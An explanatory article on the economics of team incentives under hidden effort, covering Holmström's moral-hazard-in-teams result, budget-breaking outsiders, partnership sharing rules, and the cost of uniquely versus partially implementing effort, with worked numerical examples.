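# Paying and monitoring a team whose members' effort is hidden and whose output is shared

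## A team project with hidden effort

The theory of team incentives is part of contract theory, the field of economics that studies how the terms of payment affect what people do when others cannot fully observe them. It concerns groups that produce one result together, where each member chooses how hard to work and nobody outside the group can tell who worked hard. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz raised the problem in 1972, and Bengt Holmström gave it a mathematical form in 1982. In the line of work that Eyal Winter began in the early 2000s, and that Marina Halac and others have since extended, a person or firm, called the principal, starts a project that needs the effort of several people, called the members. The principal decides what reward to promise each member, and sometimes also whose performance to measure, and keeps what is left after paying them.

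Hiring is a good example. Halac, Kremer and Winter (2021), in *Monitoring Teams*, divide the process into advertising the position, selecting applicants for interview, interviewing them and making offers, and persuading the people with offers to accept. Suppose a different employee handles each stage. Careful interviewing won't produce a good hire if the advertisement reaches nobody suitable, nor will an excellent shortlist if the last employee never phones the chosen candidate. The firm eventually learns whether it has made a good hire, but if it hasn't, it may be unable to tell which of the four employees was responsible.

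Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, argues that much production works like this. His title refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one kind, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. He also points to companies that fail through bad marketing despite excellent design, manufacturing and accounting. In Kremer's theory the chance of a mistake depends on a worker's skill, whereas in the theory of team incentives it depends on the worker's effort.

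### What a contract can depend on

A promise of payment is only useful if both sides, and in the end a court, can check whether its condition has been met. They may be able to check that "the position has a good new hire by June", but they cannot check that "you tried hard". The principal can therefore write a contract that bases pay on the joint result but not on anyone's effort, nor, in the simplest case, on the success or failure of single tasks. *Incentives in Organizations* (Winter, 2024) describes a real contract of this type from 1995, in which Continental Airlines promised every employee $65 for each month the airline ranked among the top five for punctuality.

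### The benchmark model

Most of this literature starts from the model in *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003). A team has n members with one task each. A member who works bears a cost c, which covers time, trouble and anything else he would rather avoid, and completes his task for certain. A member who shirks bears no cost and completes his task with probability α, between 0 and 1. The project succeeds only if every task is complete. The tasks' outcomes are independent, so if s members shirk, the project succeeds with probability α^s.

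The principal promises member i a bonus b_i if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The member's expected payoff is b_i × α^s, minus c if he works. Members choose simultaneously, know one another's bonuses, and care only about their expected payoffs.

The examples here use c = 1 and α = 1/2. In the hiring example, the team is certain to succeed if all four employees work. The chance of success falls to 1/2 if one shirks, 1/4 if two shirk, and 1/16 if all four shirk.

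The assumption that payments to members can never be negative matters more than it first appears to. In *Combinatorial agency*, Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues (2012) write that the principal "can pay the agents but not fine them", a restriction economists call limited liability. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, a survey of the field by Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024), shows that without this restriction, hidden effort would cost the principal nothing extra. In a project with a single member and the running values, the principal could pay him 1 on success and fine him 1 on failure. If he works, he collects 1 and bears a cost of 1, so he ends at zero. If he shirks, he wins 1 half the time and loses 1 half the time, which also averages zero. Adding a cent to the bonus makes working the better choice, and the principal pays almost exactly the member's cost of effort.

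Without the fine, he gets b − 1 from working and b/2 from shirking when the bonus is b, so he works only if b is at least 2. The principal must therefore pay him 2 for effort that costs him 1. The extra 1 is his rent, the part of his expected pay that exceeds his cost of effort. He earns it because a shirker sometimes succeeds by luck and the principal cannot punish him when he fails.

Assuming limited liability suits ordinary employment, where people have little wealth to put at stake. Fleckinger and colleagues note that members with enough money to pledge could accept the fines, which would remove the difficulty. (Older models created a similar difficulty by assuming that members dislike risk, which also makes large swings in pay expensive.) Limited liability also has two convenient effects. Nobody turns the contract down, because a member who shirks incurs no disutility and cannot lose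 money. The principal also has no reason to pay anything after a failure, because shirking makes failure more likely. *Incentive Design with Spillovers* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about failure in a richer model, where members choose how much effort to put in and their disutility rises with the square of that effort.

### Efforts that reinforce or replace one another

Some projects don't need all of their tasks done. A more general form of the model replaces α^s with a function P(k), the chance of success when k members work, and requires only that P(k) rise with k. The benchmark model is the special case P(k) = α^(n−k).

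Incentives depend on the increment P(k+1) − P(k), the amount that one more working member adds when k others already work. Efforts are complementary if the increments grow with k, so that a member's work adds more when more of the others work, and substitutable if the increments shrink. Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2009), in *Treating Equals Unequally*, used a clean example of each in a laboratory experiment with three-person teams. Their figures are units of output, but one can also read them as percentage chances of success.

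Complementary efforts:

| Members working (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(k), in percent | 20 | 40 | 65 | 100 |
| Added by one more member | 20 | 25 | 35 | – |

Substitutable efforts:

| Members working (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(k), in percent | 20 | 55 | 80 | 100 |
| Added by one more member | 35 | 25 | 20 | – |

Both teams start at 20 and end at 100, with the same three increments in opposite order. In the benchmark model, efforts are always complementary, and strongly so at α = 1/2, where each increment is twice the one before. For three members, the increments are 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2.

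Whether efforts are complementary can depend only on what counts as success. Babaioff and colleagues consider two members who each complete a task with probability 3/4 if they work and 1/4 if they shirk. If the project needs both tasks, its chance of success is 1/16 when nobody works, 3/16 when one member works and 9/16 when both do. The first member to work adds 2/16 and the second adds 6/16, so their efforts are complementary. If one completed task is enough, as when two engineers look separately for the same fault, the chances become 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16. The first member to work then adds 6/16 and the second adds 2/16, so their efforts are no longer complementary.

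Writing the chance of success as P(k) treats members as interchangeable, since only the number who work matters. Some papers drop this assumption. For example, *Fair Team Contracts* (2025) keeps the hidden effort and the payment on success but lets the chance of success depend on which members work.

### How members respond to bonuses and to each other

A bonus does not settle by itself whether a member works. If k of his colleagues work, his own effort raises the chance of success by P(k+1) − P(k), and it is worth his while when

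b_i × [P(k+1) − P(k)] ≥ c.

The left side is what his effort adds to his expected pay. His best reply is the choice that is best for him, given what the others do.

In the experiment, a participant's best choice depended on k. Working cost 90 units of the laboratory's currency. With complementary efforts, working would raise the pay of someone who received 4 per unit of output by 80 if neither colleague worked, 100 if one did and 140 if both did. He should therefore work if he expects at least one colleague to work, and otherwise shirk. With substitutable efforts and the same pay rate, working would raise his pay by 140 if neither colleague worked, 100 if one did and 80 if both did, so he should work unless he expects both to work.

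Each member must therefore guess what the others will do while they guess what he will do, and game theory provides tools for analyzing this. Suppose the benchmark model has two members, with c = 1 and α = 1/2, and the principal promises 5 to member 1 and 3 to member 2. Each cell below gives member 1's expected payoff, then member 2's.

| | Member 2 works | Member 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Member 1 works** | 4, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
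| **Member 1 shirks** | 2.5, 0.5 | 1.25, 0.75 |

If both members work, the project succeeds for certain and each gets his bonus minus his effort cost of 1. If only member 1 works, the chance of success is 1/2, so member 1 expects 2.5 minus his cost of 1, and member 2 expects 1.5 at no cost.

Working is a dominant strategy for member 1, meaning that he does better by working whatever member 2 does. He prefers to work both if member 2 works (4 against 2.5) and if member 2 shirks (1.5 against 1.25). Member 2 has no dominant strategy. He prefers to work if member 1 works (2 against 1.5) and to shirk if member 1 shirks (0.75 against 0.5).

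Member 2 can see the bonuses, though, and can do the same calculation for member 1. He concludes that member 1 will never shirk and strikes out the bottom row of the table. Working is then better for member 2 as well. This reasoning is the step-by-step elimination of dominated strategies. It removes any choice that is worse for a member whatever the others do, then repeats the check on the smaller game, where further choices may now be dominated. With more members, the process can continue, with a third member relying on the first two to work, and so on.

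The outcome in which both work is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no one gains by changing only their own choice, and it is the only one here. Other bonuses can leave several equilibria, including some in which everybody shirks. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) observes that a principal who judges a scheme by its worst equilibrium then has to make sure that only one exists.

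Nash equilibrium requires each member to have correct expectations about what the others will do. Elimination, the kind of reasoning member 2 went through, requires less. In *Monitoring Teams*, Halac and colleagues point out that with complementary efforts and no fines, if everyone working is the only equilibrium, it is also the only outcome that survives elimination. Members then need only be rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know this, and so on. That is still demanding in a large team, where the last person's confidence depends on a long chain of other people's reasoning.

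A member whose bonus makes working and shirking equally attractive might do either. Halac and colleagues therefore require a scheme to succeed once every bonus is raised by any positive amount, however small. Figures in this literature leave out that extra amount, so a quoted bonus of 2 means slightly more than 2.

### Total payoff and the principal's payoff

A payment scheme can have two goals. The first is to maximize the total payoff, which is the value of the output minus everyone's cost of effort, no matter who gets the money. If a success is worth V and k members work, the total payoff is V × P(k) − c × k. Bonuses do not appear in this formula because they only move money from the principal to the members. They affect the total only through the effort they bring about.

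The principal's payoff is P(k) multiplied by V minus the sum of the bonuses. Bonuses are a real expense to her, so any rent that a member earns reduces her payoff.

If the principal could see effort, she would pay each member c on condition that he works, which comes to 2 for two members at c = 1. Members would just break even and she would keep the whole total payoff, so whatever made the total largest would also be best for her. Babaioff and colleagues note that if she observes a member's effort only with probability q, she can pay him c/q when she sees him working and nothing otherwise. With a one-in-four chance of a check, a member who works would get 4 a quarter of the time, which again averages 1. (This leaves out the cost of the checks.) The least that two members' effort can cost her is therefore 2, and the expense of hidden effort is whatever she pays above that.

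When effort is hidden, the principal's best choice may not maximize the total payoff. Suppose a success is worth V = 4 in the two-member benchmark model. If both members work, the total payoff is 4 − 2 = 2. If neither works, the project still succeeds a quarter of the time, so the total is 1. But when his colleague works, a member's effort raises the chance of success by 1/2, so he will not work for a bonus below 2. Two such bonuses add up to 4, which leaves the principal nothing. If she promises no bonuses, neither member works and she keeps an expected 1.

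## Sharing the output among the members

A team can also do without a principal. Suppose the two members in the last example own the project themselves, and a success is worth slightly more than 4. An equal split gives each just over the 2 he needs, so each will work if he expects the other to. Their payoffs then total about 2, whereas a principal would have let both shirk.

Ownership does not always solve the problem, though. If a success is worth only 3, the total payoff is still highest when both members work, at 3 − 2 = 1, compared with 0.75 if neither works and 0.5 if only one does. But each member must gain at least 2 from a success to be willing to work, and they have only 3 to divide. Payments between the members after a failure don't help, because whatever one loses, the other receives. In a team of four, full effort gives the highest total payoff once a success is worth about 4.3,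 but the members can sustain it by sharing only if a success is worth at least 8.

A sharing rule has a balanced budget if the members' shares add up to the whole output. Much of the early work on teams is about what such rules can achieve.

### Watching the members

Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, describe two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. The men lift each piece together, so the weight they load in a day doesn't show how much each contributed. Someone could watch how quickly each man moves to the next piece, how many cigarette breaks he takes and whether the load tilts toward his side. But watching takes time and effort, so some slacking goes unnoticed, and when one man slacks, his colleague bears part of the loss.

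Outsiders might offer to replace a shirker in return for a smaller share. Alchian and Demsetz doubt that this competition is enough to prevent shirking. An outsider can't easily tell which teams have a shirker, and once he joins he has at least as much reason to shirk as the person he replaced.

Alchian and Demsetz propose having a specialist monitor the other members. Because he might shirk too, he would keep whatever remains after paying the members agreed amounts, which makes him the residual claimant. He also needs the right to dismiss members and to change one person's terms without renegotiating everyone else's. They regard someone who holds these rights, and can sell them, as the owner of a classical firm.

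Alchian and Demsetz expect profit sharing mostly in small teams, where a shirker bears a larger share of the loss he causes, and in professional work, which is harder to supervise. A supervisor can direct dock workers in detail, but to direct a lawyer as closely he would almost have to prepare the case himself.

### Why balanced shares weaken incentives

In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Holmström assumes that members can choose any amount of effort and that output depends only on their effort, not on luck.

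In a simple example, two members with efforts e₁ and e₂ produce output e₁ + e₂, and effort e costs a member e²/2. The marginal product of effort is 1 and its marginal cost is e, so the efficient effort, which maximizes the total payoff, is 1 for each member. Output is then 2, each member's cost is 1/2, and the total payoff is 1.

If the members split the output equally, each receives only half of what his extra effort produces. He stops at e = 1/2, where the marginal cost (the cost per unit of a little more effort) is also 1/2. Output falls to 1, each member's cost falls to 1/8, and the total payoff falls to 0.75.

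With n members, each member's efficient effort is still 1 and the efficient total payoff is n/2. Under equal shares, each member chooses effort 1/n, so output is 1 however large the team is.

| Members | Effort under equal shares | Total payoff under equal shares | Efficient total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 0.875 | 2 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 0.95 | 5 |
| 100 | 1/100 | 0.995 | 50 |

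In this example, unequal fixed shares give an even lower total payoff than equal shares. A member with share s chooses effort s, so the total payoff is 1 minus half the sum of the squared shares, and that sum is smallest when the shares are equal.

The dilution can be extreme in a large company. In 1988 the chemical company Du Pont introduced a bonus plan tied to the profits of its fibres division. Uno (2024), in *階層組織の失敗* ("The failure of hierarchical organization"), imagines a marketing specialist under the plan deciding whether to trim her advertising budget. If she saved $10,000 and half of that went into a bonus pool for the division's 20,000 employees, she would receive 25 cents.

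Holmström proved that no balanced rule, whether or not its shares are fixed, can achieve full efficiency under his assumptions. Let x be output, vᵢ(eᵢ) be member i's cost of effort and sᵢ(x) be his share, and suppose that every member's efficient effort is positive. The short version of the proof has four steps.

1. At the efficient efforts, a little more effort by member i adds as much to output as it adds to his cost: ∂x/∂eᵢ = vᵢ′(eᵢ).
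2. Member i looks only at his own share, so he chooses the efficient effort only if sᵢ′(x) × ∂x/∂eᵢ = vᵢ′(eᵢ).
3. Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(x) = 1. Each member must receive the whole of any small increase in output.
4. The shares add up to x, so their slopes add up to 1. But step 3 requires n slopes of 1, which add up to n. With more than one member, this is impossible.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. A contract could instead include jumps in pay, such as a bonus for reaching a target. In his full proof, Border considers what would deter a small cut in effort, without using calculus on the shares.

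In the two-member example, suppose each member is meant to put in effort 1, but output is 1.9 instead of 2. Either member could have caused this by cutting his effort to 0.9, which would have saved him 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095. To deter both members, each one's share must fall by at least 0.095 when output falls to 1.9. Together their shares must fall by at least 0.19, but output has fallen by only 0.1, and a balanced rule can't take away more than that. The same argument applies to any team. When one member cuts his effort slightly below the efficient level, he saves almost exactly as much as the team loses, so deterring all n members requires a total cut in their shares of about n times the loss.

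### An outsider who keeps the forfeited output

Holmström's solution is to give up the balanced budget. In the example, each member could receive 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. If his colleague puts in effort 1, a member who does the same ends up with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If he does any less he gets no pay, so the best he can then manage is zero. Because the smallest shortfall costs each member his entire pay, this group penalty works as well in a large team as in a small one. (It also has an equilibrium in which nobody does anything, since a member working alone would bear a cost of 2 to earn 1.)

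If output falls short, say at 1.9, the contract requires the members to give it up, but they would rather abandon the contract and share the 1.9. A member who expects this has the same incentives as under a balanced rule. The members therefore need an outsider who has a claim on the forfeited output and will insist on it. This gives the principal a different purpose from the one Alchian and Demsetz proposed, because she only has to be able to collect the forfeited output and does not have to monitor anyone.

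An outsider also makes other schemes possible. Georgiadis's lecture notes, *Module 8*, describe one in which every member receives the entire output minus a fixed fee. With two members and a fee of 1 each, the output covers one member's payment, and the outsider covers the other and collects both fees. Effort 1 is then best for a member whatever his colleague does, which removes the equilibrium where nobody works. But a member's pay is negative if output falls below 1, so he needs money of his own to cover a possible loss. The outsider ends up with 2 − x, where x is the output. This is zero when the members work efficiently and rises as output falls.

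Under either scheme, the outsider gains from the team's failure. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that this could make the efficient outcome not credible. Uno's review of their argument gives an example in which the outsider, under the group penalty, secretly offers member 2 a payment of 1.1 to put in effort 0.9. Member 2 gets more money for less work, the outsider keeps 1.9 − 1.1 = 0.8, and member 1 gets nothing for his work. If member 1 suspects such a deal, he won't work. Bringing in a second outsider to discipline the first doesn't help, because the second can make secret deals too. Eswaran and Kotwal offer this as a reason why firms pay for active supervision even though a group penalty looks much cheaper.

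Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, replies that the right payment scheme can remove the outsider's incentive to cheat. In Uno's account, the members see the output and can dismiss the outsider if it falls short. This seems a good answer when luck doesn't affect output, since a shortfall then proves that somebody cheated. If luck does affect output, the members would sometimes dismiss an honest outsider.

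Luck also weakens the group penalty. Rasmusen (2005) explains in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard* that the penalty works because even a tiny cut in effort is certain to trigger it. If output is partly random, a tiny cut only slightly raises the chance of missing the target, so members again have a reason to shirk.

The principal in the benchmark model has less reason to sabotage her team. She gets nothing if the project fails, so she prefers success as long as it is worth more than the bonuses she has promised.

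### When output shows who did not shirk

Law firms, medical practices and consulting firms often share their profits without any such outsider, and many survive. Legros (1989) therefore reexamined Holmström's assumptions in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*. The impossibility proof relies on the assumption that any member could have caused the same shortfall. If some members couldn't have, the output may be enough to rule them out as the cause.

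Suppose two members each either work, at a cost of 2, or shirk. Output is 10 if both work, 7 if only member 1 shirks and 6 if only member 2 shirks. Under an equal split, member 1 prefers to shirk, since he gets 3.5 instead of 5 − 2 = 3. The contract could instead split an output of 10 equally, but give all the output to member 2 if it is 7 and to member 1 if it is 6. A lone shirker then gets nothing, so both members work, and they still share the whole output in every case. This would fail if output were 7 whichever member shirked, because it wouldn't show who had shirked. Deterring both members would then require cutting each share by at least 2, or 4 in total, but output falls by only 3.

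Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, give the exact condition under which a balanced rule can be efficient when output does not depend on luck. Almost all teams with a finite number of possible effort levels satisfy it. The exceptions are coincidences such as the equal shortfalls above, though equal shortfalls are to be expected when identical members have identical tasks.

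Their condition also covers teams whose output depends on the weakest contribution. Let output be n × min(eᵢ), with the same effort cost of e²/2. If everyone chooses e, the total payoff is n(e − e²/2), which is largest at e = 1. Under equal shares, each member receives min(eᵢ). When the others choose 1, a member who does less loses a full unit of pay per unit of effort he withholds, and saves less than that in effort cost. If he does more, he bears the extra cost and output stays the same. So he also chooses 1, and equal shares are efficient. One member's slacking now reduces output by n times as much as in the additive example, so a share of 1/n gives him enough incentive to work.

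The same reasoning supports every lower common effort, so equal shares permit the efficient outcome here but don't guarantee it. If the others choose 0.3, a member gains nothing by doing more and loses by doing less. When two members both choose 0.3, their total payoff is 0.51 instead of 1.

Holmström's result does apply when output is smooth and additive, but Legros and Matthews show that the members can still come very close to efficiency if one of them occasionally shirks on purpose. In the two-member example, member 1 could put in effort 1 with probability 99% and effort 0 with probability 1%. The contract pays him just enough to cover whatever effort the output implies, assuming that member 2 has put in 1, so he is willing to do either. Member 2 receives the rest. With no further penalty, member 2 would gain about 0.24 by cutting his effort to about 1/2. But if he does so when member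 1 is idle, output falls below 1, which could never happen if member 2 put in 1. The contract can therefore make him pay member 1 a fine of 25 whenever output is below 1. A 1% chance of losing 25 outweighs the gain, so member 2 puts in 1, never pays the fine, and the expected total payoff is 0.995.

The weakness is that the fine is 25 times the team's entire efficient payoff. Legros and Matthews note that only the members' liability limits how close the team can get to efficiency. This approach is much less useful for members who cannot pay a fine.

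### Lotteries and rankings

Holmström also assumed that members care only about their average pay. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, shows that members who dislike risk can punish themselves without giving any money away. If output falls short, they hold a lottery among themselves. The money stays within the team, so the budget balances, but the uncertainty makes every member worse off before the draw.

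Suppose four members can each lose up to 10 and a shortfall leaves an output of 2. In a "scapegoat" lottery, one member chosen at random pays 10 and the other three receive 4 each. In a "massacre", three members chosen at random pay 10 each and the fourth receives 32. Average pay is 0.5 in both, but the massacre is much riskier. Rasmusen proves that the massacre can induce efficient effort whenever any balanced rule can, if members are wealthy enough or risk-averse enough.

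After seeing a low output, all of the members would prefer to cancel the lottery before the names are drawn, so they need to hold the draw early or make it automatic. Rasmusen's model also leaves out bad luck in production. With bad luck, a hard-working team would sometimes have to carry out the massacre, so the milder lottery might be better.

Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer (2015), in *How to share it out*, instead add some information about individuals. They assume that the team has a ranking of its members' efforts which is often wrong, but which a contract can use. Their own model also covers a leader who knows more than the others about how productive the team is, but the basic idea works in the two-member example too. Let a member's chance of ranking first equal his part of the total effort, e₁/(e₁ + e₂) for member 1, and give the whole output to whoever ranks first. Member 1's expected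 pay is then

(e₁ + e₂) × e₁/(e₁ + e₂) = e₁.

Each member expects to receive exactly what he adds to output, so he chooses effort 1 whatever his colleague does. The budget balances, and nobody pays a fine. Members who dislike risk would object to winner-takes-all pay, but a better ranking makes it unnecessary. If the ranking responded twice as strongly to differences in effort around the efficient level, it would be enough to give three quarters of the output to the member ranked first and one quarter to the other. The scheme still works when output is random, as long as the luck averages out and members care only about average pay.

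The improvement comes from measuring something besides total output, much as Alchian and Demsetz wanted, although the measurement can be crude. Measuring output in more detail can serve the same purpose. Battaglini's *Joint Production in Teams* shows that if each member chooses a single effort level, a team of three or more can generally find an efficient balanced rule, without fines, once it observes two separate dimensions of output. A team of two needs to observe three dimensions.

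The benchmark model has no such extra measurement. When a success is worth 3, though, an outsider could help the two members by promising each a bonus of 2 for a success in return for 0.5 paid in advance. She would break even on a success, and each member would end up with 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. But she would gain 1 from a failure, and the members would need money to pay her before the project had earned any.

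## Rewards that permit effort and rewards that guarantee it

In the last example, the outsider promises each member a bonus of 2 and counts on both to work, but they might not. Suppose a principal promises each member 2.2, slightly more than the minimum, so that there are no ties. Each cell again gives member 1's expected payoff, then member 2's.

| | Member 2 works | Member 2 shirks |
|---|---|---|
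| **Member 1 works** | 1.2, 1.2 | 0.1, 1.1 |
| **Member 1 shirks** | 1.1, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.55 |

If both members work, each expects 1.2 after the cost of effort, and shirking would lower that to 1.1. If both shirk, each expects 0.55. A member who then chose to work would bear a cost of 1 to raise the chance of success from 1/4 to 1/2, which would add only 0.55 to his expected pay and leave him with 0.1. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, even though each member's payoff is less than half as large when both shirk.

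A member's choice depends on the probability q that he gives to his colleague working. His own effort raises the chance of success by (1 + q)/4 on average, so with a bonus of b he works if q is at least 4/b − 1. At b = 2.2 he has to be about 82% sure that his colleague will work, and at b = 2 he has to be certain. Economists use the term strategic risk for the risk that colleagues will shirk and make a member's own effort worth less. This risk grows with the size of the team. With a bonus of 2.2 in a team of ten, a member has to be about 98% sure of each of his nine colleagues.

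### Partial and unique implementation

A payment scheme partially implements effort if everyone working is a Nash equilibrium, even if there are others. It uniquely implements effort if everyone working is the only Nash equilibrium. Winter calls a uniquely implementing scheme "incentive inducing". Halac (2024), in *Contracting for Coordination*, describes the same requirement as planning for the worst case, the equilibrium with the least effort.

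For partial implementation, each member only has to prefer working when everyone else works. The smallest bonus that achieves this is

b_i = c_i / [P(all) − P(all but i)],

where c_i is member i's cost of effort, P(all) is the chance of success when everyone works, and P(all but i) is the chance when only he shirks. In the benchmark model this is c/(1 − α) = 2 for each member, so effort costs the principal 4 in a team of two and 8 in a team of four. Yuan (2026), in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting*, shows that even an elaborate mechanism can't guarantee full effort for less than the sum of these bonuses.

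If efforts are substitutable, these bonuses already provide a guarantee. When two engineers look separately for the same fault, the first to work adds 6/16 to the chance of success and the second adds 2/16. A bonus of 8 is just enough to make the second willing to work, and it would raise a lone worker's expected pay by 3, so each engineer works whatever the other does. Halac therefore says that planning for the worst case has "no bite" when efforts are substitutable.

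When efforts are complementary, a member adds less by working alone than by working alongside the other, so he needs a larger bonus to work alone. In the two-member benchmark, that bonus is 4. Only one member has to receive it, because the other can then rely on him and will work for 2. Guaranteeing that both work therefore costs 6 in total.

The problem can arise even when effort is visible. In an example from Halac, the principal can see whether each of two people takes part in a joint activity. Taking part costs a person 1 if the other does too and 2 if the other doesn't. Payments of 1 each make joint participation an equilibrium, but to guarantee it, the principal must raise one payment to 2.

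These figures again leave out a small extra amount. With a bonus of exactly 4, a member whose colleague shirks expects a payoff of 1 whether he works or not, so it is still an equilibrium for both to shirk. Any extra payment to him removes that equilibrium, but there is no smallest extra payment, so the principal can bring the total as close to 6 as she likes but cannot reach it. Halac and colleagues note that one could instead assume that indifferent members choose to work.

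### How the concern arose

Early work on paying several people usually looked for partial implementation. Mookherjee (1984), in *Optimal Incentive Schemes with Many Agents*, takes this approach and ends by discussing its problems. Glover (2012), in *Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents*, explains that the contract that looks best for the principal typically has other equilibria, and the members may tacitly settle on one they prefer. Ma (1988) proposed removing such equilibria by having members send reports to the principal.

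In the benchmark model, the members do not want to collude in this way because joint shirking is worse for them too. They would all shirk only if they mistrusted one another.

Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1992) suggested that monitoring may be valuable because it avoids bad equilibria, and Halac and colleagues build their theory of monitoring on that idea. Holmström and others had found that, when members care only about their average pay, a principal may do as well by observing the joint result as by observing each member's contribution. The benchmark model gives the same answer under partial implementation. The principal would have to pay 4 in all whether she saw only the joint result or checked each task separately and paid 2 for each one completed. Monitoring seems pointless by that measure, contrary to Alchian and Demsetz, but it lets the principal base each member's pay only on his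 own task, and he will then work whatever his colleague does.

### Is a guarantee worth paying for?

The case for unique implementation rests on three claims, each open to dispute: the principal can't choose which equilibrium the members play, the members may fear one another's shirking, and a failed project would cost her more than higher bonuses.

The principal can't dictate the equilibrium, but she can try to influence it by announcing that she expects everyone to work. Everyone working is also the best outcome for the members, so it seems a natural focal point, an outcome that people expect one another to choose because it stands out. But shirking also stands out as the safe choice, since a shirker in the table never expects less than 0.55, while a worker may be left with 0.1.

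Members might also overcome their fears by talking, since neither gains by breaking an agreement to work. But a promise to work isn't very informative, because a member who intends to shirk would make the same promise to get his colleague to work, which raises his own payoff from 0.55 to 1.1.

Custom may be more reliable than promises, because members who have always worked hard together have good reason to expect each other to continue. But a new team has no such history, and a team can also develop a habit of shirking. Kets and Sandroni (2015) argue that homogeneous groups are good at avoiding miscoordination but can get stuck in an inefficient equilibrium.

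Glover points out that when a team works together repeatedly, the principal may benefit from having several equilibria. If members can see one another's effort, they can threaten to punish shirking by later moving to a worse equilibrium. They lose this threat under a scheme that removes the worse equilibrium.

The principal's choice between lower bonuses and higher ones that guarantee effort depends on the value of success and the probability that both members would shirk under the lower bonuses. Suppose a success is worth 20. With two bonuses of 2, the principal expects 16 if both members work and 4 if both shirk. With the guarantee, she gets 14 for certain, so the guarantee is better if the probability that both would otherwise shirk is more than 1/6. If a success is worth only 10, the probability must be more than 4/9. A principal with a valuable project should therefore pay for the guarantee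 even if she thinks her team will probably cooperate, but one with a less valuable project might reasonably take the risk.

She could also choose something in between, because any bonus above 2 reduces the confidence that members need. *Unraveling Coordination Problem* (Heijmans, 2023) uses global games, in which players have slightly different private information about the payoffs. This small uncertainty can leave only one equilibrium. For two identical members, the usual result is that each acts as if his colleague were equally likely to work or shirk. Under the formula above, each would then work for a bonus of 8/3, or about 5.33 in total. Heijmans finds more generally that identical players should receive equal subsidies. But the saving depends on this uncertainty, whereas the guarantee at 6 holds when members know the payoffs exactly.

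### If members can move together

In a Nash equilibrium, no one can gain by changing only his own choice. If members can coordinate, a stricter test makes sense. Robert Aumann introduced the concept of strong equilibrium in 1959. An outcome is a strong equilibrium if no group of members can change their choices together so that every member of the group gains.

In the table, joint work passes this test, but joint shirking fails it because the two members could both switch to working and each get 1.2 instead of 0.55. The same is true in a benchmark team of any size when every bonus is slightly above 2. If s members shirk, each of them expects about 2 × (1/2)^s, which is at most about 1. If they all switched to working, each would get slightly more than 1 after his effort cost, which is more than he got by shirking. Winter shows in general that, with complementary efforts, equal bonuses at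 the level needed for partial implementation are optimal if members play a strong equilibrium.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider people who can talk freely but can't make binding agreements. In a coalition-proof equilibrium, a joint change counts against an outcome only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that none of the people involved would later abandon it. A joint switch from shirking to working is self-enforcing because nobody then gains by going back. The low bonuses are therefore enough under this concept too, though Yuan observes that it assumes a strongly cooperative workplace.

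If a principal pays enough to guarantee effort, team members can't undo the guarantee by talking to each other. Moreno and Wooders (1996) show that if eliminating dominated strategies leaves only one outcome, that outcome is coalition-proof even when players can randomize their choices jointly.

### Why elimination gives the same answer

An outcome is rationalizable if every member's choice in it survives the step-by-step elimination described earlier. In most games, having only one Nash equilibrium doesn't mean having only one rationalizable outcome, because members can hold mistaken beliefs. When efforts are complementary and there are no fines, the two conditions are equivalent by a theorem of Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1990). The reasoning is simple when each member only chooses whether to work.

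1. Suppose that everyone else shirks, the most discouraging situation a member can face. Anyone who would work even then will work whatever he believes, because more effort by others only makes his own effort more valuable.
2. Take those members' effort as given, and look for others who would now work even if everyone else shirked. Add them, and repeat until nobody new joins.
3. When the process stops, the remaining members prefer to shirk given who is working. Those already working still want to work, because the later additions only strengthened their incentives. The stopping point is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

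If everyone working is the only Nash equilibrium, the process can't stop before everyone is working. With bonuses of 2.2 each, it stops immediately, with everybody shirking. With the earlier bonuses of 5 and 3, it adds member 1 and then member 2.

Members can follow this reasoning without having worked together or agreed on what to do. They need only the chain of confidence in one another's rationality described earlier, which economists call common knowledge of rationality.

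### When efforts are not complementary

In *Unique Implementation in Team Production*, Wu (2024) studies teams without complementary efforts. Wu compares Nash equilibrium and rationalizability with correlated equilibrium, in which members can coordinate through signals, for example by talking or drawing up a random rota.

Wu proves that guaranteeing effort costs the same under all three concepts if the chance of success depends only on how many members work. In one example, three people each have an effort cost of 1/2. The first to work adds 1/2 to the chance of success. The second adds only 1/6, because two people can deadlock over decisions, and the third adds 1/3 by breaking ties. Bonuses of 1.5 each, or 4.5 in total, make full effort an equilibrium, but they also allow equilibria in which exactly one person works. Ruling those out raises the total to 7.5 under all three concepts.

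The costs can differ if it also matters who works. Wu's next example has a manager and two junior members, again with effort costs of 1/2. The manager achieves little alone but works well with a junior.

| Who works | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Manager alone | 1/6 |
| One junior alone | 1/2 |
| Two juniors | 2/3 |
| Manager and one junior | 3/4 |
| Everyone | 1 |

With bonuses slightly above 2, a member works if his effort adds at least 1/4. A junior therefore shirks only if he expects the other junior to be working alone, and the manager shirks only if he expects neither junior to work. Wu shows that everyone working is then the only Nash equilibrium, at a total cost of 6.

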